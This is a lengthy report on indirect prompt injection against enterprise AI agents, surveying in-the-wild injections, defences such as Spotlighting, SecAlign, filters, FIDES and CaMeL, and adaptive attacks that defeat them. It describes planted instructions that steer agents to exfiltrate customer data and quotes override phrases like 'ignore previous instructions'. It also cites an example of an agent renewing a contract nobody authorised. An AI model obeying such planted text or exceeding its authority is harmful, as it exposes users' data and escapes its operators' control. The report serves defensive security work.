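A realistic test would therefore start with the places where outsiders can put text into the agent's context. The company would plant instructions in each place, aimed at the most harmful actions. It would run the test on a copy of the agent that has the same permissions but uses invented records. It should count every harmful action, including any that the agent openly reports. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it adds a connector or the vendor changes the model, because either can change the result.

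The number of trials matters too. If none of 50 test attacks works, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 7 percent, even if chance is the only source of error. The result also gives little information about whether someone could succeed by repeatedly changing the text.

### What real attackers have tried

The likelihood of a successful attack on an assistant depends on both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts. In 2026, several companies published evidence of how often people try.

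Google ran the largest search, in April. Its researchers looked for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google said many of the matches were false alarms from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection.

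The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine promotion, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks. A small number tried to make an AI send data, including one that sought a computer's password file and login keys. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that it had not seen many advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025, and that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale".

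Security vendors have described the same kind of evidence in more alarming terms. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists instructions that attackers planted on live websites to commit financial fraud, delete data or steal API keys. Forcepoint found them by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This method catches only clumsy attackers, so it can't show how many careful ones there are.

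Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote in March that attackers were using prompt injections on web pages. Its main example was a scam page selling "military glasses", which contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the page as an advertisement. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a deployed ad-checking system.

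Unit 42's severity levels need the same caution. Unit 42 could rarely see whether an injection had worked, so it rated each one by what the attacker wanted. A web page with instructions for an AI to delete a database is therefore rated "critical", even if every AI that reads the page ignores them.

The best evidence involving workplace assistants comes from Microsoft's February post on links that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The user got a summary, but the link also carried an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source on finance. Some prompts added whole paragraphs of advertising. Promoters of free software for making these buttons describe it as a way to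 increase a website's presence in AI memory.

All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor, and none appeared to be a criminal group. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that displays unwanted advertisements. It also gives an invented example of what might follow, in which a finance chief signs a multimillion-dollar contract on the advice of a poisoned assistant. Microsoft reported no case in which anyone lost money, and did not measure how often the prompts changed an assistant's memory. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time. The count of 50 prompts also does not show how many people were affected, because one prompt can appear in any number of emails.

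Companies can look for these links themselves using searches published by Microsoft. Some check emails and Teams messages for links to assistants with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the link, and others show who clicked on them. A link in an inbox is evidence of an attempt, and a click shows that the attempt reached an assistant. To find out whether it worked, companies have to check what the assistant has saved.

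### Is the risk overstated?

There is a reasonable case that the threat is overstated. Researchers carried out all the thefts from Gemini and Copilot described in earlier sections, usually from their own accounts, and no one has publicly confirmed that criminals used the same flaws. CISA's assessments list no exploitation of Rehberger's flaw or of a similar one described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). Most of the injected instructions that people plant on websites are pranks or marketing. Many of the warnings come from companies that sell protection. Vendors can also fix a flaw for all their customers at once, often before it becomes public.

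Criminals can also send ordinary phishing emails, which work whether or not the victim uses an assistant. The sender doesn't have to guess which model will read the email or whether the user will ask the right question. Nothing in the 2026 reports shows that prompt injection would earn a criminal more for the same effort.

This evidence is limited because the searches did not cover the places where attacks on assistants would be easiest to miss. Google examined public web pages but not social media, and an archive of websites contains no private emails, calendar invitations or company documents, which were the routes into Gemini and Copilot. Theft through an assistant may also look like normal use, and the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot did not record changes to the assistant's memory. A vendor may therefore have no evidence of real attacks because its systems did not record them.

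Despite the low numbers, Google's security team treats indirect prompt injection as a continuing problem. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

The low number of known attacks is most reassuring for people whom nobody has a particular reason to target. Someone with an ordinary inbox is probably in more danger from phishing. The low number is less reassuring for a company whose agent reads a public form, can look up customer records and can send email. One competitor or thief targeting the company would be enough to put it at risk, and the number of injections on the public web is very weak evidence of whether such a person exists.

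## Can models and filters learn to ignore planted instructions?

Models and filters can learn to ignore most of the planted instructions in standard tests. A company facing a determined attacker needs more than that, because the attacker can study a defence and keep changing the text until it gets through. When researchers did this, they broke defences that had stopped nearly every attack in earlier tests.

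Developers use three main methods. They mark outside text so that the model can recognise it, train the model to give such text less authority, or add a filter that looks for attacks.

### Marking outside text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's marking method, Spotlighting. The software alters outside text before adding it to the context. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model never to obey instructions in text altered this way.

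The simplest version, delimiting, puts a symbol before and after the text. An attacker can fake these symbols, just like the tags Apple recommends. Datamarking avoids this by replacing every space with a marker, so "the meeting has moved" might become "the^meeting^has^moved". Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which a capable model can decode.

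The researchers tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents. Each contained a variation of one simple attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent, encoding cut it to zero, and delimiting only halved it. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes when it decoded the encoded text, though GPT-4 decoded it well.

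These models date from 2023, and the attacks were not designed to beat Spotlighting. Spotlighting also depends on the model following the system prompt's explanation of the markers.

### Training the model to prefer the user

Models can be trained to make the distinction themselves. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a project by Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, did this with several open models. The project's software first sorts the text into separate message types for the system prompt, the user's request and outside data. It prevents outside data from creating a genuine marker for another type, although an attacker can still write an imitation.

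In one of their examples, the user asks for a recipe for a dish. The outside data contains the word "omelette", followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The researchers give the model two possible answers to learn from: the wanted one is an omelette recipe, and the unwanted one is about yoga. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(u) / p₀(u))])

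Here p(w) and p(u) are the probabilities that the model gives the wanted and unwanted answers, and p₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the model favours the recipe over the yoga answer more strongly than it did before training.

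An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. This taught models to ignore the last instruction they received, even if it came from the user. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents that call tools, a model trained this way completed only 15.5 percent of its ordinary tasks. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data raised this to 84.5 percent.

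The improved training reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7 to 1.9 percent for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then attacked the model with a search similar to the one behind Neural Exec. On a different test, this attack succeeded 47.1 percent of the time, down from 98.1 percent before training. They concluded that prompt injection "is not solved".

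The method also requires the software to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, so it can't handle cases like "do what Anna asks in her email" or the use of a skill.

### Filters and false alarms

A filter can screen text before it reaches the assistant's model, or check the answer afterwards. Many filters are small language models trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The filter gives each text a score, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a filter of this general kind, trained on a private dataset. Google also uses classifiers to protect Gemini, including the one it improved after SafeBreach's notification attack.

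Filters are convenient because a developer can add or update one without retraining the assistant. But ordinary emails often contain instructions, such as "please send the report to Maria". A filter that processes only the email can't determine whether the sender was addressing a colleague or an AI assistant. A small filter may also be unable to interpret a language or encoding that the assistant's model can, as Chang and colleagues point out.

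Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant processes 1,000,000 documents, of which 10 contain injections. A filter that catches 99 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary documents would find about 10 attacks (0.99 × 10 = 9.9). It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms (0.01 × 999,990), so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

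If the software blocked everything the filter flagged, users would lose access to 10,000 harmless documents. If it asked people to review the alarms, they would soon learn to dismiss them without reading. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would still leave about 100 false alarms for 10 attacks, and raising the threshold that far would usually make the filter miss more attacks.

### A public test with an email assistant

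Microsoft and several research institutes tested all these kinds of defence in a competition to attack a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people submitted 461,640 emails in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant send a message with the right recipient and content. One level also required the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker. Participants knew how each defence worked and learned which steps had succeeded. They could not see the assistant's answers, the system prompt or the exact name of the mail tool.

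In the first round, less than 1 percent of emails (about 3,000 of 371,000) completed every step. The filters caught another 21,400 that had made the assistant send exactly the required message. Flagged emails triggered the mail tool about 19 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the rest. Wording strong enough to control the model apparently also made an email easier to detect.

Two of the filters worked differently from Prompt Shields. The "LLM judge" was a general language model instructed to look for injections. TaskTracker compared the assistant's internal activity before and after it read outside text, looking for signs that its task had changed. The table shows how the defences performed.

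| Defence | Teams that beat it on the data-theft level | Average attempts before a team's first success | Ordinary emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Does not flag emails |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0–5.7% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 17% | Not reported | 10% |

The first column covers teams attacking GPT-4o-mini. The second covers all levels of the first round but excludes teams that never succeeded. The number of attempts varied enormously between teams, so a skilled attacker might need far fewer than the average.

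The false-alarm rates come from a separate test on 1,000 real emails from Enron, an energy company whose mail became a public research collection. Prompt Shields flagged none of them, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as almost 0.4 percent, or about 3,700 false alarms per million emails. At their rate of 10 percent, the combined filters would raise about 100,000 per million.

Spotlighting's results were harder to interpret. With Phi-3 and a long context, it stopped almost every attack, but the researchers suspect that this was because the model couldn't process the altered text. If so, an assistant with this defence would also be unable to read its user's mail.

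For the second round, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier emails. Participants sent 90,916 more emails, and none beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined. This is the best evidence here for using several defences together. But fewer people took part, the round left out the data-theft level, and the organisers changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change helped most.

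The filters also caught a smaller share of the newer attacks. Two versions of Prompt Shields detected 60 and 68 percent of the first-round emails that had triggered the mail tool, but only 43 and 49 percent of those from the second round. The LLM judge detected 99.4 percent and then 96.5 percent, but running a general language model on every email costs much more.

### Why fixed tests make defences look better

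Most of the low attack success rates that developers report come from tests on fixed collections of attacks. Many of these attacks predate the defence, so they could not target its particular weaknesses. The developers may also have trained the defence on similar examples, in which case it can learn to recognise those examples without learning to resist injection more generally.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which were designed or adjusted for each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their automated attacks, a program generated a text, measured how close it came to working and used the result to generate better ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

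All the defences failed, most of them in more than 90 percent of cases. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1 percent of the time, but the automated search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. The search also succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against a fourth, PIGuard.

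Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as something the assistant had to do before it could complete the user's task, such as a company procedure for moving a meeting. Reminding the model of the user's request is little help against this, because the model treats the harmful action as part of that request. A filter trained to spot phrases like "ignore your instructions" also has nothing obvious to detect, because these texts don't tell the model to abandon the user's task.

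Another defence, MELON, ran the assistant twice. The second time, it replaced the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the outside text. If the assistant tried to take the same actions in both runs, those actions probably came from planted text. The search beat MELON 76 percent of the time without information about the defence, and 95 percent of the time with the details. The more effective planted texts had a different effect when the assistant was only summarising.

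Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computing power and, for the filters, access to the confidence scores. An outsider emailing a stranger's assistant would normally have neither the scores nor any feedback. The experiments therefore show that someone can break these defences, but not that it is easy. The researchers still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

Later results, including those for web browsing in *BrowseSafe++*, have followed the same pattern. Munirathinam (2026), an independent developer, reports a much smaller test of an open-source filter in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before they were adapted to it and none afterwards. Adding that detector also raised the false alarm rate on a set of harmless prompts from 0.9 to 3.8 percent. In another test, the full set of filters caught all 20 texts that had beaten a different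 detector, but those texts had targeted only that detector.

### Are newer models harder to hijack?

Google DeepMind says that training on attacks made Gemini 2.5 more resistant without noticeably harming its other abilities. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tests resistance. An automated attacker looks for one planted text that will work in many invented conversations, without advance access to the user's private data. An attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls a function that would send the private data out. The tests use the model alone, without the additional protections in Google's products.

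Tests by outside researchers show large improvements on some tasks and none on others. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Chen and colleagues ran AgentDojo and SEP. SEP tests whether a model follows instructions placed in data, but gives it no tools to misuse. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their competition. None of these attacks adapted to the model being tested.

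| Model | AgentDojo | SEP | Replayed LLMail-Inject emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 37.4 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.2 | 52.6 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9 | 76.9 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3 | 74.6 | Not tested |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 1.9 | 4.0 | 32.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 rarely followed planted instructions in AgentDojo, but it followed more than half of those in SEP and more than a fifth of those in the emails. This may be because developers have concentrated on preventing harmful actions with tools, which matter more than an irrelevant answer. But the emails also asked for a harmful action with tools, and people had written them for other models. The Gemini comparison is also imperfect because Flash is a smaller, cheaper type of model than Pro.

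Newer models have continued to improve, but smaller ones are still more vulnerable. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model write 500 new emails using techniques from the competition. Ten worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on GPT-5.4-mini, which is newer but smaller. This affects products such as Copilot Studio, which may pass part of a task to a smaller model. The researchers did not try to improve the emails that failed, so both models are probably more vulnerable than this test showed.

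In Gray Swan AI's replay of successful attacks, Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor, and results also varied widely between companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 2.5 percent of the attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53 percent on Qwen3 VL 235B. On Kimi K2, 30 percent worked when the model could reason before answering and 35 percent when it could not. The replayed attacks were also fixed, and few of them had beaten the strongest models.

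Developers often publish the results of prompt injection tests in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. A customer needs to know who ran the test, whether the attackers could adapt their attacks, how many attempts they had and whether the product's filters were on. Without these details, a drop in the attack success rate from one model to the next may show only that the newer model has learned to handle an old test.

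### Can developers remove the flaw?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that developers may never fully remove the flaw, because language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers emphasise that attacks are succeeding less often, but Shi and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, also say that training alone cannot fully solve the problem and that nobody can list every possible attack. They recommend defences at several levels.

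The practical disagreement is about how far a company can rely on a low attack success rate. If the Centre is right, a company should assume that some planted text will eventually work, and should not give an assistant any power that would be disastrous if an attacker controlled it. Better models would make successful attacks rarer, but would not justify removing the other protections.

If attack success rates keep falling, companies can reasonably use assistants for more tasks where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as sorting newsletters. Paying invoices without approval is a poor candidate because a single successful attack could cost more than the assistant saves.

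High-stakes tasks require an attack success rate lower than current tests can easily confirm. Suppose a company wants at most a 1 percent chance that any of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed. Each attempt could then have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. To show that a model was that resistant, testers would need about 370,000 attempts without a single success, more than Gray Swan's participants made against all 13 models combined. The result would still apply only to attacks like those tested.

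## How can an enterprise limit the damage when an attack succeeds?

An enterprise can limit the damage by working out what an agent could do if an attacker controlled it, then restricting those actions with software that planted text can't change. A useful measure is the "maximum completed effect", which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines as the worst outcome an agent can produce before a separate person or system has to make a decision. For an agent that only drafts replies for an employee to send, this may be a misleading draft, but an agent that sends replies itself could leak the company's whole customer list.

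### Taking away what the agent doesn't need

The most effective control is to remove an input, a data store or an outlet, because no planted text can make an agent use a function it doesn't have. The agent in the earlier example had 36 possible routes for data theft, and removing one outlet would eliminate 12 of them.

The next most effective control is to limit what the agent's account can do. OpenAI recommends giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's. Each task then gets credentials that expire quickly and work for one system and one kind of action. The software keeps these credentials out of the model's context, so the model can't reveal them.

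An agent can exceed its authority even without an attack. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and pays to renew it so that it can keep processing them. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a new contract. An attacker could exploit the same gap between what an agent's account permits and what its task requires.

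Some tasks need broad access. For example, a customer-service agent may have to look up any customer, so its account can't be limited to a few records. Requiring a login helps, because the database can then release only the signed-in person's records. However, a login requirement would not have stopped ShareLeak.

A company can also restrict where the agent sends things. The mail software can take the recipient's address from the customer's file and ignore any address the model supplies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests allowing requests only to web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones the agent has put together. That would block the usual trick of attaching stolen data to a web address. A list of permitted sites is weaker, since EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got data out through a permitted Microsoft service that forwarded the request.

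### Labels that follow the data

An agent that can email only approved recipients can still send them the wrong data, such as another customer's order. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and checking them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from Microsoft called FIDES.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. If the software combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and its readers are the people who could read both:

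readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only staff and Anna may read Anna's order, and only staff and Ben may read Ben's. Then only staff may read a text based on both orders, so the agent can't send it to either customer. A model's output gets the combined labels of everything in its context, because the software can't determine which parts of the context influenced the output.

Before a tool runs, an ordinary program checks the labels against the company's rules. Under the trusted-action rule, the agent can take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. Under the permitted-flow rule, the agent can send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The program blocks any action that breaks these rules, even if the model generates a call for it.

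These labels alone soon make an agent useless, because one email from outside makes the whole context untrusted and the trusted-action rule then blocks every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and giving the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires a fact from the text, the main model queries a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another labelled variable. The software can limit that answer to yes or no. A company may decide to let an agent act on such an answer, since a single yes or no can hardly contain an instruction.

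CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses the same pair of models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model receives the user's request, but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program containing every tool call the task may need. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy written as a Python function allows or denies each tool call before it runs. Planted text can change a value or affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a tool call to the program. FIDES is more flexible because its main model plans one step at a time and can open a variable if it has to, though the context then becomes untrusted.

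### When a public form asks for the customer list

Suppose an agent answers enquiries from a public form, as in ShareLeak, and an attacker uses the comment field to tell it to email all the customer records to an outside address. With labels and both rules, but without FIDES's variables, the attack would go as follows:

1. The agent starts with the company's instruction to answer new enquiries, which is trusted.
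2. It reads the form. The comment is untrusted, so the whole context becomes untrusted.
3. The model follows the planted text and asks for the customer records. Looking them up sends nothing out, so the rules allow it. Only staff may read the records, so the context is now both untrusted and restricted to staff.
4. The model asks to email the records to the attacker. The trusted-action rule blocks the call because the context is untrusted. The permitted-flow rule would also block it, because the attacker is not on the staff.

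With FIDES's variables, the attack would normally fail at step 2, because the main model would never read the comment. With CaMeL, the privileged model would have written the program before any model read the comment.

A legitimate reply is harder to handle. If the customer's address comes from the form, planted text might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. Even a correct program would then send the customer's order details to the attacker. A policy that limits who may read the data can prevent this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, describes one that stops confidential documents from going to unauthorised recipients.

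An address from a public form is always untrusted, so a strict trusted-action rule would also block every legitimate reply. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool that sends data out satisfy either this rule or one that checks whether the recipient may read the data. The agent could then send a public price list to anyone, but Anna's order only to Anna, and the customer list to no outsider. Planted text could still make the reply wrong, for example by changing a price.

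### How many tasks the rules block

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and the rules off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. No attacks succeeded against either with the rules on. These counts leave out cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, such as attacks marked as successful although a rule had blocked the tool.

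The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The unprotected agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across the four settings, compared with 50 percent for FIDES. Some of the loss is deliberate. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a file that an attacker could have written, the rules have to stop most of the resulting actions. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or opened variables needlessly. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate for travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

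The test also gave FIDES nearly ideal labels, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it labels a shared folder as trusted and an attacker gets a document into it, the trusted-action rule won't block actions that the document's planted instructions trigger.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) independently ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as it completed with them off. With the policies off, CaMeL's separation of the two models wasn't always enough to stop attacks. For a task that required following a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the contents of the attacker's file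 could determine which tool ran.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send the variable out, which reveals that the balance is high.

Their own agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with the rules on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both times when the task was to pay a bill using a text file that the attacker had replaced. In both runs, Randori's plan had "endorsed" the file, which means relabelling untrusted data as trusted. Without endorsement the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do ordinary tasks that depended on such files. The low total also overstates how effective the labels were, because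 in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the agent's program would never have contained. Those attacks would usually have failed without labels.

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three connected CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator had the records summarised and put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent trusted the whole request, so its program included an extra step that emailed the data to an outsider.

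The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 percent with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. Data policies might have blocked the email to the outsider, but the agents had none.

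### The Rule of Two

Meta offers a simpler test for companies that can't label all their data. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

These properties are close to Willison's three conditions, except that the last is broader, much as it is in Apple's version. An agent that needs all three should not act unless a person approves its actions or the company has another reliable check on them.

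Meta illustrates each permitted pair with an invented agent. A travel assistant may search the web and use a customer's private details if the customer confirms every booking and payment. A research assistant may submit forms on any website if its browser has no saved logins and it has little access to private information. A coding agent may change a company's production systems if it accepts data only from approved authors. An agent can also switch pairs during a session. For example, it can research a question on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

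The rule is useful because a manager can apply it without knowing how the model works, but it depends on classifying inputs correctly. The coding agent is safe only if the approved authors' files are clean, but in Måløy's Word attack the second infected source was the company's own report. A travel assistant that can't act alone can still persuade its user to book the wrong hotel. Meta says the rule doesn't cover such misinformation and doesn't replace least privilege.

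Memory poisoning is a bigger problem for a rule that applies to one session at a time, because an instruction planted in one session can take effect in a later one that appears to have no untrusted input. Chang and colleagues describe a similar gap in data-flow control, where a rule from an untrusted email can return from memory as trusted guidance. A company should therefore treat memory as untrusted input unless software controls what goes into it.

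### Asking a person to approve

Requiring employees to approve an agent's actions can stop an attack that every filter has missed. An employee who sees that an agent is about to email 5,000 customer records to an unknown address will probably refuse. But if they have already approved 80 ordinary emails that day, they may approve this one without reading it.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different agent designs need. On AgentDojo, an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, because the agent had to ask only when an action broke a rule. FIDES reduced it to 19.

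Prudentia, a new agent, builds on FIDES. It gives the planning model the rules, so the model can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59 percent of tasks without any approval, compared with 50 percent for FIDES and 24 percent for the agent that always asked. With o4-mini, it needed 19 approvals, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks.

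The researchers counted the approvals but didn't test how well people decide what to approve. They assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and refuse every malicious one, and their finding that no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo depends on this. They also cite earlier research on "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see too many security prompts begin to approve them without thinking.

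Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user makes one decision instead of ten. But a mistake has wider consequences, because a user who endorses an email also endorses any instruction hidden in it in white text. Chang and colleagues point out that such a review depends on the screen showing everything the model receives, and that even then people may fail to understand or reject what they see.

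An attacker may also influence the confirmation question. In Yair's attack on Gemini, the user thought they were approving something harmless. In Prudentia, a fixed program decides when to ask, so planted text can't prevent the question from appearing. But Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker might still manipulate the information on the screen. They suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data. Showing the recipient and attachments directly from the tool call, instead of the model's description of them, would also help.

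*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends that approvals expire and cover a limited set of actions, and that fixed rules apply even after a person has approved an action. Windows' "Allow always" option is much broader, giving an agent lasting access to six folders.

CaMeL can detect a missing approval too late. Suppose a company requires its security team to approve disconnecting a computer from the network, but an agent's plan leaves out the request for approval. CaMeL would detect the omission only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before any tool runs and has the model repair any problems it finds. CaMeLoT only approximates how loops behave, so it may reject some safe plans.

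### What the vendor fixes and what the customer controls

Microsoft and Google made server-side fixes for most of the flaws described earlier, but the customer still decides how much a hijacked assistant can reach. When a provider runs the agent, OpenAI makes the provider responsible for securing the service and keeping each customer's data separate. The customer is responsible for controlling who can use the agent, what it can access, what it may do and when it needs approval.

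The table applies this division to the assistants in late 2026.

| Assistant | What the vendor has to fix | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on Windows | The separation between the agent's account and the user's | Whether agents are on, their access to folders, and their connectors and apps |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio | Filters, lists of permitted sites and display flaws | Employees' access to files, and each custom agent's inputs, account, login and tools |
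| Gemini | Filters and built-in confirmation steps | Who can add calendar events, which apps Gemini can use, and its access to phone notifications |
| Siri AI | The models, the system's filters and iOS itself | How soon phones get updates, and which content and actions the company's own apps offer to Siri |

Some of these controls are coarse. Microsoft tells people to limit which apps a Windows agent can use by installing apps for particular users or specifically for their agents. That is practical for a payroll program on a few computers, but laborious for hundreds of programs. Microsoft says an agent's permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound", but its preview settings for folders did not achieve this.

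The warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OWASP's advice on system prompts, both described earlier, also support enforcing limits outside the model. OpenAI refers security managers to OWASP's 2026 list of risks for agents and to the "zero trust" guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, but notes that many such frameworks are still being adapted to agents. A proposed internet standard for how agents prove their identity was still a draft in August 2026.

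### Responding to an attack

OpenAI recommends keeping records that connect the person or system that started the work with the agent, the task, each action and its result. To trace an injection, a company would also need to record which emails, files and memories were in the agent's context. Without that, investigators may see that the agent emailed a customer list but not which message contained the instruction. These records can contain private data, so the agent should not be able to read or delete them.

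Switching off the agent's login may not stop an attack in progress, because credentials it already has may still work. OpenAI advises companies to stop issuing the agent new credentials, end its running tasks and sessions, and tell connected systems to reject its existing credentials. Companies should also test this procedure before they need it.

The enterprise then has to find anything the attacker left behind. This means checking the assistant's memory for planted entries, saving a copy as evidence, and then deleting the entries. The email or document that the instruction came from also has to be removed, or the assistant may read it and save the instruction again. In an attack like Måløy's, every document Copilot produced from the infected one has to be removed too.

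The company can then add the attack to its regular tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running injection tests automatically as part of software development, because filters, prompts, tool descriptions and search systems all change. Running them on a schedule as well would catch changes that a cloud vendor makes on its own.

### One agent before and after

A hypothetical furniture company has an agent that answers 200 enquiries a day from a public form. About 120 are general questions, 60 are about existing orders, and 20 ask for a refund or a change to an order. The agent uses a sales manager's account, which can open the records of all 40,000 customers. The agent can also email anyone and open any web address. It has all three of Meta's properties and nobody supervises it, so one successful injection could expose every customer's record.

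The company first removes the agent's access to the web, so the agent has to give customers a tracking number instead of checking the courier's tracking page for them. It then replaces the sales manager's account with one that can retrieve only one order per enquiry, and only if the order number and email address on the form match the customer's file. The limit of one order matters because Tenable's travel agent got round a similar restriction by calling a single-record function three times.

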